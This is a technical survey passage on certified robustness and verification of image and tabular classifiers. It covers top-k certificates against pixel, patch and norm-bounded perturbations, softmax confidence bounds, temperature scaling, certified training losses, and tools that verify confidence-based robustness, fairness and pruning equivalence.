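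Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and σ is 0.5. Considered separately, each rival could match class 1's probability at a distance of 0.068, so the counting test certifies that class 1 stays in the top 2 only up to that radius. But the probabilities sum to one, so both rivals can match class 1 at the same time only if its probability falls to a third or less. That requires a distance of at least 0.089, which is the radius the formula gives.

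Jia and colleagues proved that this radius is the largest possible unless one assumes more about the original network than bounds on its class probabilities. For k = 1, it reduces to the known radius for the predicted class.

The exact probabilities are unknown in practice, so the method estimates bounds on them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The certificate is therefore statistical, with a failure probability of at most 0.1 percent in the main experiments. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network run without noise.

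On ImageNet, 46.6 percent of the test images had a certificate that their correct label stays in first place under any perturbation of Euclidean length below 0.5. The share was 57.8 percent for staying in the top 3 and 62.8 percent for the top 5. On CIFAR-10, it was 45.2 percent for first place and 67.2 percent for the top 3.

### Whose membership to certify

Jia and colleagues computed these percentages by certifying the true label of each test image. Leino and Fredrikson object that a deployed system doesn't know the true label, so it can't tell which class to certify. They argue that certifying the predicted label instead would defeat the purpose of top-k predictions, which are useful when any of the k classes might be right.

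They considered certifying that each of the k classes stays in the top k, then taking the smallest radius. This test requires the whole set to stay fixed, so an input can fail it even when its first-place class is stable. They therefore recommend relaxed top-K robustness.

The objection concerns the evaluation and doesn't affect the theorem, which holds for any class y. A deployed system could run the calculation for each of its k answers and show a radius next to each. A doctor who receives five possible diagnoses might want to know that the most dangerous one cannot drop off the list, even if the fifth could change.

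### Changing a few pixels

An attacker may also change a few pixels by any amount. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) certified top-k membership against this attack with a different kind of randomness. Their classifier keeps a small random selection of pixels, blanks out the rest, and classifies the result with the original network. It repeats this many times and ranks the classes by how often they are predicted.

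A changed pixel matters only when the random selection includes it. For CIFAR-10, each selection kept 50 of the 1,024 pixels, so an attacker who changes five pixels can influence about 22 percent of the selections. In the worst case, y loses all of that 22 percent and the rivals' combined gain is the same amount, because each selection produces only one label.

For y to be in the top k, they require it to have a higher probability than the least probable member of every group of k rivals. An earlier method for top-1 predictions bounded each class independently. They note that this method does not extend directly to top-k predictions, because the bounds for several rivals have to be derived together.

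When an attacker could change five pixels, 69.2 percent of the tested ImageNet images had a certificate that the true label stayed in the top 3. Converting the earlier Gaussian-noise certificate to this kind of attack gave only 9.0 percent. The certified radius for k > 1 is almost tight, in that no method with the same information could certify more than one additional pixel.

### Patches and the cost of separate comparisons

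A patch attack changes every pixel in one region of the image, as a sticker on a product would. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies defences that classify many partial views of an image and let each view vote for a class. A patch can affect only the views it overlaps, so if it overlaps at most Δ views, the attacker controls at most Δ votes. The defence can check every view and patch position, so its certificates have no sampling error.

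Two earlier defences, PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet, tested top-k predictions by counting the rival classes that could reach the true class's vote total if the attacker gave each one all Δ affected votes. The count had to be below k. With 1,000 classes, this test in effect allows the attacker 999Δ votes, because each of the 999 comparisons assumes the full Δ.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with 17 views of a panda. Nine vote for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat". A patch overlaps three of the panda views, which leaves six panda votes that the attacker cannot change. Either rival could reach seven votes with the attacker's three, so the counting test cannot certify "panda" for the top 2. But raising both rivals to six votes would take four votes, and the attacker has only three, so "panda" stays in the top 2 for this patch position.

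The CostCert method turns this into a general test. For each patch position, it counts the votes the attacker can't control and finds how many more rival classes would have to catch up with the true class to push it out of the top k. It then takes that many rivals, starting with the closest, and adds up the votes they would need to catch up. If the total exceeds Δ for every patch position, the true class stays in the top k.

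CostCert can sort the classes by votes instead of searching through groups of rivals, because the group that can overtake most easily always consists of the rivals with the fewest votes to make up. Sorting isn't enough for logits in a perturbation ball, because the hidden layers can link changes in the rivals' logits in complicated ways.

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on the same votes from an ImageNet classifier. The table shows the percentage of images with a certificate when the patch covers 2 percent of the image. A separate column shows PatchGuard with its masking step, which discards some suspicious votes.

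| k | Counting test | Counting test with masking | CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 47.2 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| 4 | 51.2 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| 5 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 66.4 |

For k = 1, one rival is enough to displace the true class, so comparing rivals separately loses nothing, and the counting test and CostCert certify the same share. The gap between the two grows with k, reaching 14.3 percentage points at k = 5. Masking recovers some of the loss but lowers the classifier's ordinary top-5 accuracy from 87.7 to 85.1 percent.

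The difference is extreme for large patches. A square patch 96 pixels wide covers about 18 percent of the image and overlaps up to 114 of the 224 views. For 2,365 ImageNet images, every view votes for the correct class, so that class keeps at least 110 votes under attack. Any one rival could get 114 votes, so the counting test treats all 999 rivals as threats and certifies the correct class only for the top 1,000, which includes every class. Raising two rivals to 110 votes each would take 220 votes, more than the 114 the attacker can control, so CostCert certifies the correct class for the top 2.

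## What the sign and the size of a margin say about confidence

An argmax certificate depends only on the signs of the margins z_y − z_j, while confidence depends on their sizes.

Dividing all logits by a temperature T divides every margin by T, which leaves every argmax certificate valid but changes the confidence to

p_y = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−(z_y − z_j)/T))

If y leads every rival, each exponential in the sum grows with T, so the confidence falls as T rises. It approaches 1 as T goes to zero and 1/K as T grows without limit. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and y leads all nine rivals by 1:

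| Temperature | Margin after division | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9996 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.232 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.109 |

The same holds for the lowest confidence in a certified ball. It falls continuously from 1 towards 1/K as T rises, so for any value strictly between 1/K and 1, some temperature makes the lowest confidence equal to it. The label is certified at all of these temperatures.

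Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by T has the same effect as an explicit temperature setting, so two networks with the same architecture can satisfy exactly the same argmax specifications and still differ greatly in confidence.

Developers often adjust the softmax temperature after training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised this as a remedy for overconfident classifiers. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling is the only linear recalibration that never changes a prediction. A linear map that preserves the argmax of every logit vector must multiply all logits by the same positive number and add a common amount to each. Adding a common amount doesn't change the softmax output, so the temperature is the only thing left to adjust.

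Only the top class is guaranteed to lose probability as the temperature T rises. With logits (2, 1.5, 0), the probability of class 2 rises from 0.007 at T = 0.1 to 0.348 at T = 1, but then falls towards 1/3 at high temperatures.

### What a certified label implies

A certified label has the largest of K probabilities that sum to one, so its confidence is above 1/K everywhere in the ball. This lower bound is 10 percent for ten classes and 0.1 percent for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Every rival's probability is also below 1/2, because a rival at 1/2 or more would at least tie with y.

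A class with probability above 1/2 must be the predicted class, since the others share less than half of the probability. A proof that p_y stays above 1/2 throughout the ball is therefore an argmax certificate. Below 1/2, a class's probability alone may not determine whether it is predicted. Class 1 has probability 0.4 in both (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.45, 0.15), but is predicted only in the first.

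In practice, confidence can fall a long way towards its minimum while the prediction stays the same. Afzal and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 photograph that a network classifies as a ship with 96.17 percent confidence. A perturbation of at most 16/255 per pixel value reduces this to 22.21 percent. The network still predicts "ship", and they count the image as robust in the standard sense.

### From margins to a confidence bound

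The sizes of the margins do limit how far confidence can fall. Suppose a verifier has proved that z_y − z_j ≥ m_j throughout the ball for every rival j. Each exponential in the softmax formula is then at most exp(−m_j), so at T = 1

p_y ≥ 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−m_j))

In the toy network's ball of radius 0.1, the margins are at least 0.2 over class 2 and 0.9 over class 3. The confidence is therefore at least 1/(1 + 0.819 + 0.407) = 0.449. It equals this bound at the corner (0.9, 0.6) because both margins reach their minimum there.

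Wei and colleagues use this bound as a starting point for tighter ones. If the m_j come from separate bounds on the toy network's logits, they are only 0 and 0.9, and the confidence bound drops to 0.416.

With two classes there is only one margin, so the bound is exact whenever m_j is the exact minimum. With three or more classes, the margins may reach their minima at different inputs, in which case the bound combines worst cases that never occur together.

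For example, let the input be a number t between −1 and 1, and let the logits be (3, −2t, 2t). Class 1's margins are 3 + 2t and 3 − 2t. Each has a minimum of 1, but at opposite ends of the range. The bound is 1/(1 + 2e⁻¹) = 0.576. When one margin is 1, the other is 5, so the lowest confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁵) = 0.727.

If the m_j are exact minima, they also give an upper bound on the lowest confidence. At the input where rival j's margin is smallest, that rival alone limits the confidence to at most 1/(1 + exp(−m_j)). For ten classes with nine minimum margins of 1, the lowest confidence is therefore between 0.232 and 0.731. It is 0.232 if all nine margins reach their minimum at the same input, and close to 0.731 if each reaches its minimum at a different input, where the other margins are large.

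### The same bound as a training loss

The cross-entropy loss equals −ln p_y when y is the correct label, so the negative logarithm of the confidence bound is an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball:

worst-case cross-entropy ≤ ln(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−m_j))

For the toy network at radius 0.1, this is 0.800, if class 1 is the correct label.

Certified training with this bound goes back to Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, who used it to train deep ReLU networks. Their argument has two steps:

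1. Subtract z_y from every logit. Softmax ignores a common shift, so the loss stays the same. The correct class now has the value 0 and each rival has the value z_j − z_y.
2. Replace each rival's value with its upper bound, −m_j. The loss rises with every rival's value, so the result is at least as large as the loss at any input in the ball.

The argument holds for any loss that increases with the rivals' logits and stays the same when the same constant is added to every logit. Wong and Kolter's procedure for computing the m_j is differentiable, so ordinary gradient-based training can reduce the resulting loss.

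On MNIST at radius 0.1, their trained network had an ordinary test error of 1.80 percent, and they certified the correct label for all but 5.82 percent of the test images. A conventionally trained network had a lower test error, 1.07 percent, but the same method could not certify any images for it.

Wong and Kolter use the same list of margin bounds for the certificate and the loss. The certificate requires only that none of the bounds is negative, while the loss depends on their exact values. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) also describes using the bounds for both purposes, and *Certified Training* (2022) obtains its robust cross-entropy by inserting bounds on the logit differences into the ordinary formula.

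A certified loss therefore gives a confidence guarantee. If the bound for an image is 0.1, the correct class has a probability of at least e^(−0.1) = 0.905 everywhere in the ball. If the bound is below ln 2 (about 0.693), that probability stays above 1/2, so the label is certified too. An average certified loss is less informative, because an average of 0.1 still allows up to 14 percent of the images to have a certified loss of ln 2 or more, and some of these may have no label certificate.

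A loss guarantees a minimum confidence only if it is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* explains that computing the worst-case loss exactly is as hard as exact verification, and that more recent methods get better results by combining upper bounds with the losses found by attacks. A combined loss can be lower than the worst-case loss, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum confidence.

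### Two linear tests for a confidence threshold

The exact condition for the confidence in y to be at least τ, for instance 0.9, involves exponentials. Two conditions on the margins alone approximate it, one necessary and one sufficient.

The first considers one rival at a time. Leaving the other rivals out of the softmax formula can only raise the result, so p_y ≤ 1/(1 + exp(−(z_y − z_j))) for each rival j. If p_y is at least τ, the right-hand side must be too, which gives a necessary condition:

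z_y − z_j ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ)) for every j ≠ y

The second treats every rival as if it were as close as the closest one. If all margins are at least m, then p_y ≥ 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)). Requiring this to be at least τ and solving for m gives a sufficient condition:

z_y − z_j ≥ ln((K − 1)τ/(1 − τ)) for every j ≠ y

The two thresholds differ by ln(K − 1) for any value of τ. The difference is zero for two classes, 2.20 for ten and 6.91 for 1,000. If the softmax uses a temperature T and the margins are measured before the logits are divided by T, both thresholds are multiplied by T.

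Afzal and colleagues prove both conditions, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and build verification queries from them. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove the necessary one and calculate how far below τ the confidence can be when an input passes it. The worst case occurs when all rivals are exactly at the threshold, and the confidence is then

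τ / (τ + (K − 1)(1 − τ))

The sufficient test errs in the other direction. An input can fail it because one rival is slightly too close, even when the others have almost no probability. The last two columns of the table show how large both errors can be.

| Classes | τ | Necessary margin | Sufficient margin | Lowest confidence that can pass the necessary test | Confidence up to which an input can fail the sufficient test |
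|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 0.500 | 0.988 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 6.79 | 0.917 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 9.10 | 0.009 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 11.50 | 0.090 | 0.99999 |

With 1,000 classes, an input with less than 1 percent confidence can pass the necessary test for 90 percent, because the 999 rivals can each be much less likely than y and still have most of the probability between them. Teuber and colleagues show that the shortfall of confidence below τ disappears as τ approaches 1, but with many classes τ has to be very close to 1 before the shortfall becomes small. For ten classes, the largest shortfall is 0.5, at τ = 0.75, where an input with a confidence of 0.25 can pass.

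A verifier can prove that confidence stays at or above τ by showing that every margin meets the sufficient threshold throughout the ball. A single input where some margin is below the necessary threshold disproves the claim. If the smallest margin lies between the two thresholds, neither test is conclusive.

Teuber and colleagues need the necessary test because they want to prove a statement about every input that a network classifies with high confidence. Their linear condition must therefore include all such inputs, even if it also includes some others.

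When a verifier has a separate bound for each rival, it can use a less demanding sufficient test than one threshold for all:

Σ_{j≠y} exp(−m_j) ≤ (1 − τ)/τ

For τ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.111. Suppose there are ten classes, and y leads one rival by at least 2.5 and the other eight by at least 6. The close rival contributes at most 0.082 and the others at most 0.020 in total, so the sum is at most 0.102 and the confidence is at least 0.907. These margins would fail the single-threshold test, because the smallest guaranteed margin, 2.5, is below 4.39.

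### The exact condition

The exact condition replaces the closest rival with a smooth combination of all rivals, called log-sum-exp:

LSE = ln Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j)

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use it to write softmax as a sigmoid, p_y = 1/(1 + exp(−(z_y − LSE))). The confidence is therefore at least τ exactly when

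z_y − LSE ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ))

This has the same threshold as the necessary test, but LSE replaces the single rival logit. LSE is never below the largest rival logit and exceeds it by at most ln(K − 1), which happens when all rivals tie. Replacing LSE with its lower bound gives the necessary test, and replacing it with its upper bound gives the sufficient one.

The lower bound on softmax in Athavale and colleagues' paper adds ln(K − 1) where it should subtract it. With three equal logits, the printed formula gives a lower bound of 2/3 for a probability that is 1/3. The error makes no difference with two classes, since ln 1 is zero.

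*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses a version with an adjustable sharpness t as a differentiable substitute for the smallest margin:

z_y − (1/t) ln Σ_{j≠y} exp(t·z_j)

This soft margin is at most ln(K − 1)/t below the smallest margin. When t = 1/T, it determines the confidence at temperature T. At low temperatures the confidence depends almost entirely on the closest rival, but the number of rivals matters more as the temperature rises.

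### Why the acceptable set is convex but the search is not

LSE is a convex function of the logits, so z_y − LSE is concave. The logit vectors with confidence of at least τ therefore form a convex set, so any weighted average of two such vectors is also in the set.

With three classes, class 1 has two margins, a and b, and its softmax probability is at least τ = 0.9 when e^(−a) + e^(−b) ≤ 0.111. If the margins are equal, both must be at least 2.89. If a is 2.3, b must be at least 4.52, and if a is ln 9 (about 2.20) or less, no value of b is enough. The boundary of this set is a curve, so no finite list of linear conditions describes it exactly.

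A verifier, however, has to look for violations, which lie outside the acceptable set. For argmax robustness, they fall into K − 1 groups, one per rival class, and each group is convex because a single linear inequality defines it. For confidence with three or more classes, the boundary is curved, so no finite number of convex sets exactly covers the violations.

Finding the lowest confidence means minimising the concave function z_y − LSE, which can have several local minima. In the example with logits (3, −2t, 2t), suppose t ranges from −1 to 0.8 instead. A search that starts at t = 0.3 and moves only towards lower confidence ends at t = 0.8, where the confidence is 0.796. The true minimum is 0.727, at t = −1. With a threshold of 0.75, the search would miss the violation, even though the logits are linear in t.

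In a ReLU network, the set of logit vectors that inputs in the ball can produce is generally not convex. Wong and Kolter enclose it in a larger convex set and minimise each margin over that set with a linear program, or with a faster lower bound on its solution. Finding the lowest confidence over the larger set is still difficult, because minimising a concave function over a convex set is a non-convex problem. Finding the highest confidence is easier, because maximising a concave function over a convex set is a convex problem.

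Wei and colleagues make the minimisation tractable by replacing softmax with a convex function that never exceeds it. Between two known limits, an exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so replacing the exponentials in softmax's denominator with these lines can only lower the result. A standard solver can then minimise the convex function. The minimum is a sound lower bound on confidence, but it may be lower than the true minimum.

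They tested this on ensembles of five networks that average their probabilities, using the first 100 MNIST test images. The average cross-entropy was 0.105 without perturbation. At a radius of 4/256, they proved that the average worst-case value is at most 0.690, compared with 0.726 using earlier linear bounds on softmax. The new bounds took an average of 92 seconds per image and the linear ones 11, with a general-purpose solver not optimised for the task.

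### A verdict or a recorded margin

Whether an argmax certificate gives information about confidence depends on what the verifier reports. A yes/no verdict is the same at every temperature, so with only the verdict, the lowest confidence could be anywhere strictly between 1/K and 1. A user who has only the verdict therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 1/K, however accurate the verifier is.

If the verifier also records the bounds m_j, the user can calculate a confidence bound without rerunning the verifier. For any temperature T chosen later, the user replaces m_j with m_j/T. With the toy network's recorded margins of 0.2 and 0.9, the confidence bound is 0.545 at T = 0.5 and 0.393 at T = 2.

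Some tools report only the smallest margin. The user then has to assume that all K − 1 rivals are equally close, so the same margin guarantees less confidence when there are more classes. A smallest margin of 5 guarantees a confidence of 0.943 with ten classes, but only 0.129 with 1,000.

A recorded margin can also be much smaller than the true one, because branch and bound stops working on a subproblem as soon as its bound is positive. If it stops at 0.01 for every rival, the confidence bound is barely above 1/K, even if the true margins are large. A user who needs a confidence of 0.9 from a ten-class network should set the verifier to prove that every margin is at least 4.39.

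## Verifying properties that mention confidence

A user can calculate a confidence bound from recorded margins after the verifier has finished, or write a condition on confidence into the specification itself. Afzal and colleagues define three properties with such a condition for the ball around one input, and Athavale and colleagues define one for the entire input space.

### Four properties

Let c be the class the network predicts at the centre x, let p_c be the softmax probability of c, and let conf(x′) be the softmax probability of the class the network predicts at x′.

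- Relaxed robustness tolerates a new label if the network is unsure of it. At every x′ in the ball, the predicted class is c or conf(x′) < τ.
- Strong robustness puts a floor under the confidence. If p_c(x) ≥ τ₁, then at every x′ in the ball the predicted class is c and p_c(x′) > τ₂, where τ₂ is lower than τ₁.
- Smoothness limits how far the confidence can move in either direction: |p_c(x′) − p_c(x)| < τ at every x′ in the ball.
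- Confidence-based global robustness covers all pairs of inputs. If x and x′ lie within distance ε of each other and conf(x) > κ, the network predicts the same class at both.

In one of Afzal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples, the network recognises a horse with 86 percent confidence, but a perturbation of at most 16/255 makes it predict "deer" with only 24 percent confidence. The verifier proved that no perturbation in the ball gives a wrong label 80 percent confidence or more, so the image passes relaxed robustness at that threshold although it is not argmax-robust. The ship photograph whose confidence falls from 96 to 22 percent keeps its label but fails strong robustness with a floor of 30 percent.

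Strong robustness implies argmax robustness if the centre's confidence reaches τ₁, and imposes no condition below τ₁. Relaxed robustness is weaker than argmax robustness, but the two coincide when τ is 1/K or less, because no prediction has a confidence below 1/K. Smoothness implies argmax robustness only if p_c(x) − τ is at least 1/2, because the probability of class c then stays above 1/2.

The toy network passes and fails these tests in different combinations:

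| Property | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax robustness | holds | fails |
| Relaxed, τ = 0.5 | holds | holds |
| Strong, τ₁ = 0.6 and τ₂ = 0.5 | fails | fails |
| Smoothness, τ = 0.35 | holds | holds |

At radius 0.1, the label is stable, but its probability drops as low as 0.449, which is below the floor. At radius 0.15, class 2 becomes the predicted label near one corner, though its probability there never exceeds 0.417. Across the whole radius-0.15 region, the probability of class 1 ranges from 0.342 to 0.880. It stays within 0.323 of its value at the centre, so smoothness holds even though the label changes.

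Without the condition on confidence, only a network that gives the same answer everywhere could be globally robust, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. At the boundary, the top two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above 1/2. A network can therefore satisfy the property for some κ above 1/2 if its confidence rises slowly enough with distance from the boundary.

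The pairwise Lipschitz constants from GloRo Nets give a simple sufficient test. If an input is classified with confidence above κ, the predicted class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)). If ε times the constant for each pair of classes is at most this threshold, the predicted class stays the same within distance ε of the input.

Global robustness is also equivalent to relaxed robustness at every point of the input space, except in how the two treat a confidence of exactly κ. If x and x′ are swapped in its definition, global robustness requires any x′ near x to have the same label as x or a confidence of at most κ.

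### Which way an approximation may err

Whether an approximation of softmax is safe depends on the role that confidence plays in the property.

In relaxed and global robustness, high confidence determines which inputs the verifier must check. It may check too many but must not skip any, so it needs an upper bound on confidence. In strong robustness, the verifier must prove that confidence is high, so it needs a lower bound. Verifying smoothness requires both bounds. A loose bound can cause false alarms, but it can't lead the verifier to prove a property that doesn't hold.

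Both estimates follow from the bounds on log-sum-exp. If m is the lead of a class over its closest rival and σ is the sigmoid function, the probability p of that class satisfies

σ(m − ln(K − 1)) ≤ p ≤ σ(m)

For K classes, the two sides differ by at most (√(K − 1) − 1)/(√(K − 1) + 1). This bound is zero for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.5 for ten and 0.94 for 1,000.

In the toy network's ball of radius 0.15, class 2, the wrong label, leads its closest rival by at most 0.2, so the upper estimate of its confidence is σ(0.2) = 0.55. A verifier that uses this estimate can prove relaxed robustness for τ above 0.55. At τ = 0.5 it would report the corner (0.85, 0.65) as a counterexample, although class 2's confidence there is only 0.417.

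### Comparing two runs of one network

Global robustness compares two runs of the same network, while standard verifiers analyse one run. Athavale and colleagues therefore join two copies of the network, with identical weights but separate inputs, into a single network. The solver Marabou searches for a pair of inputs that are close together, where the first copy is confident and the second predicts a different class. If no such pair exists, the property holds. Marabou cannot express "a different class" directly, so Athavale and colleagues run a separate query for each class.

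The softmax approximation has two steps. The first replaces all the rival logits with the largest one, which Marabou can handle because it supports maxima. With only one rival, softmax reduces to a sigmoid. The second step approximates the sigmoid with 35 straight segments, with an error of at most 0.005.

Their theory uses the lower estimate of confidence, which is unsafe for this property because it can miss confident inputs. To compensate, they lower the threshold by the largest possible error. With three classes, a guarantee for κ = 0.95 would require a proof at about 0.77. With ten classes, a guarantee for κ = 0.9 would require a proof at about 0.4, but their theorem applies only when the estimated confidence is above 1/2. They say the method is limited to networks with two to five outputs.

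The sign error in the printed formula can make the lower estimate exceed the true confidence when there are three or more classes. Afzal and colleagues reproduce the formula with the correct minus sign.

Athavale and colleagues tested networks of up to 50 neurons on four datasets about people. They found counterexamples to the robustness of one network, which classifies applicants in a German credit dataset as good or bad risks, at confidence thresholds below 0.7. Above 0.75, they proved it robust even for their largest input distance. A binary search found the 0.75 threshold in 45 seconds. They proved the other three networks robust for every threshold above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

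Some of these networks may be robust mainly because they rarely change their answer. About 70 percent of the people in the German dataset are good risks, and the network is right 71 percent of the time. The network for the Adult dataset, which predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, is right 77 percent of the time, and about 76 percent of the people in that dataset earn less. A network that always gave the more common answer would be almost as accurate and perfectly robust.

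The same method can check fairness by requiring the two inputs to differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and agree in the others up to a small tolerance. The COMPAS network in the table has three outputs and uses data about a commercial tool that judges consult on the risk of reoffending.

| Network and attribute | Threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, gender | 0.5 | proof | 10 seconds |
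| German credit, age | 0.5 | proof | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.999 | proof | 171 minutes |

When Athavale and colleagues ran the actual network on Marabou's counterexample for the 0.99 threshold, the network's confidence was 0.969, so the counterexample does not refute fairness at 0.99. They conclude that the network is unfair for thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, with the range between undecided. A true confidence below the tool's threshold suggests that the approximation overestimated it, as the formula with the wrong sign would.

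The proof at 0.999 also deserves some caution because the segments can be off by 0.005, five times the distance from 0.999 to 1. For two-class networks such as the German credit one, the segments are the only source of error. The paper's theorem allows an error of 0.01, although the paper describes the two-class case as free of error.

### Comparing a pruned network with the original

Pruning removes neurons from a trained network to make it smaller and faster. Teuber and colleagues verify that the pruned network still agrees with the original wherever the original is confident. For every input in a region, if the original gives a class a probability of at least δ, the pruned network must also predict that class, but it can do so with any level of confidence.

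They select the confident inputs with the necessary margin test, which needs no segments and is safe because it passes every confident input, along with some others. With five classes, those others can have a confidence as low as 0.692 at δ = 0.9, but no lower than 0.961 at δ = 0.99. Athavale and colleagues' method must allow for an error of at least 0.33 with five classes, whatever the threshold.

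The confidence condition also makes the proof easier. If the original network's lead is at least t and pruning reduces it by less than t, the pruned network predicts the same class. Without the condition, t is zero, so a bound on the difference between the networks helps only if it shows that the lead doesn't shrink at all.

Their tool, VeryDiff, uses this by bounding the difference between the two networks layer by layer, as well as each network separately. Like the merged last layer for logit margins, the difference bounds capture what the two quantities have in common. These extra bounds only slowed the tool down when checking plain equivalence, but with the confidence condition they made it up to 677 times faster on some queries at δ = 0.99.

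The main test used a task from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where networks that sort particle jets in real time have to be very small. Teuber and colleagues trained four networks to distinguish five types of jet, then removed 10 to 50 percent of their neurons and briefly retrained them. This gave 40 pruned networks and 1,600 queries with different thresholds and input regions. VeryDiff certified 77 queries and α,β-CROWN certified 18. On queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5.

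These figures probably overstate the advantage that users with better hardware would see, because α,β-CROWN can use graphics processors but ran on a single processor thread. Many of the uncertified queries may be false. Pruning cut the accuracy of some networks from about 75 percent to below 40 percent, so those pruned networks must often disagree with the originals.

α,β-CROWN produced guarantees for only ten of the networks, and VeryDiff matched or improved the threshold for each. In the three cases where the tools matched, they could prove agreement only at δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which Teuber and colleagues call an extremely limited guarantee. They also prove that the confidence-based problem is NP-hard, so faster bounds do not remove the exponential worst case.

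### Compiling conditions into extra layers

Afzal and colleagues wanted to check many properties without modifying a verifier for each one. Their specification language allows linear comparisons between logits and comparisons of a class's confidence with a constant, joined by "and" and "or". It can express relaxed robustness, strong robustness and smoothness.

Their compiler first replaces every confidence condition with a stronger linear one. To prove that confidence is below τ, the verifier must show that the lead over some rival is below the necessary threshold. To prove that it is above τ, the verifier must show that the lead over every rival exceeds the sufficient threshold. A network that satisfies the stronger conditions also satisfies the original ones, so any error this replacement introduces is a false alarm.

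With ten classes, a reported counterexample to relaxed robustness at 80 percent may have a confidence of only 31 percent, and a reported violation of a 30 percent floor may have a confidence as high as 79 percent. Counts of counterexamples under the linear conditions can therefore overstate how often a network violates the original property.

The compiler then turns the linear conditions into ReLU layers behind the logits. A single list of "and" or "or" conditions needs only a sum of ReLUs, but relaxed robustness combines both. A violation in the toy network means that class 2 leads both of its rivals by enough, or that class 3 does. For τ = 0.6, "enough" means at least the necessary threshold, ln 1.5 = 0.405. In simplified form, the construction works like this:

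1. For class 2, compute v₂ = ReLU(0.405 − (z₂ − z₁)) + ReLU(0.405 − (z₂ − z₃)). This is zero exactly when both leads are large enough.
2. Compute v₃ for class 3 in the same way.
3. Choose a small positive number η and compute s = ReLU(η − v₂) + ReLU(η − v₃).

Step 3 needs the subtraction because zero means "true" after an "and", but a sum of ReLUs can express "or" only if positive numbers mean "true". If either v₂ or v₃ is zero, s is at least η. A proof that s stays below η throughout the ball therefore rules out a violation. At the corner (0.85, 0.65), v₂ is 0.205 and v₃ is 1.71, so s is zero for any η up to 0.205.

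This step can also cause false alarms, because v₂ may be slightly above zero but still smaller than η. Afzal and colleagues set η to 0.0001 and prove that, for conditions of this form, a false alarm misses each linear condition by at most 2η. They saw no false alarms in their experiments. Rewriting a nested formula as one flat list can make it exponentially longer, but the number of neurons in the extra layers grows only in proportion to the size of the original formula. The final condition concerns a single number, so gradient attacks can work on it too.

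Marabou could take these properties directly, but on handwritten digits it was faster when they were encoded as extra layers. α,β-CROWN, which had no interface for such properties, was faster still with the extra layers.

The experiments cover 8,870 queries, including some on a network with 138 million parameters. The datasets contain only 458 combinations of a network and an input region, so each was presumably tested under many properties and thresholds. The largest network accounts for 18 combinations, and 11 of those timed out at every threshold for relaxed robustness. Only one of the 18 had a counterexample to argmax robustness. For that combination, relaxed robustness timed out at thresholds of 60 and 80 percent and was proved at 90 and 95 percent.

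Raising the confidence threshold τ generally produced more proofs and fewer timeouts on the digits and CIFAR-10, because the verifier has fewer inputs to check. It made no difference for the traffic-sign networks, where the verifier found a counterexample at every threshold up to 98 percent in 42 of 45 cases and timed out in the other three. One network classified an 80 km/h sign correctly with 100 percent confidence, but a perturbation of 5/255 made it predict 120 km/h with 99.99 percent confidence.

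### Convex bounds on the probabilities

A linear threshold is enough for a yes/no condition on confidence, but other specifications use the probabilities themselves. Wei and colleagues bound two measures of how good a network's probabilities are, the cross-entropy and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the ideal output, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Lower is better for both measures, so the verifier bounds the highest value each can take in the ball.

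A convex solver can handle softmax if a convex function bounds each probability from below and a concave function bounds it from above, because the points between these bounds form a convex set. Wei and colleagues derive two such pairs of bounds, both starting from q = 1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j − z_i).

One pair of bounds uses p_i = 1/q. The lower bound replaces each exponential in q with a straight line between its endpoints, and the upper bound replaces the curve 1/q with such a line. The other pair uses p_i = exp(−ln q) and also replaces only the parts that would keep the lower bound from being convex or the upper bound from being concave. Earlier methods used straight lines at every step, so their errors built up.

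For two classes, suppose the verifier knows only that z₂ − z₁ lies between −2 and 2. When the logits are equal, the true probability is 0.5 and the bounds are:

| Bound on p₁ | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant over the whole range | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Earlier linear bounds | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| From 1/q | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| From exp(−ln q) | 0.324 | 0.665 |

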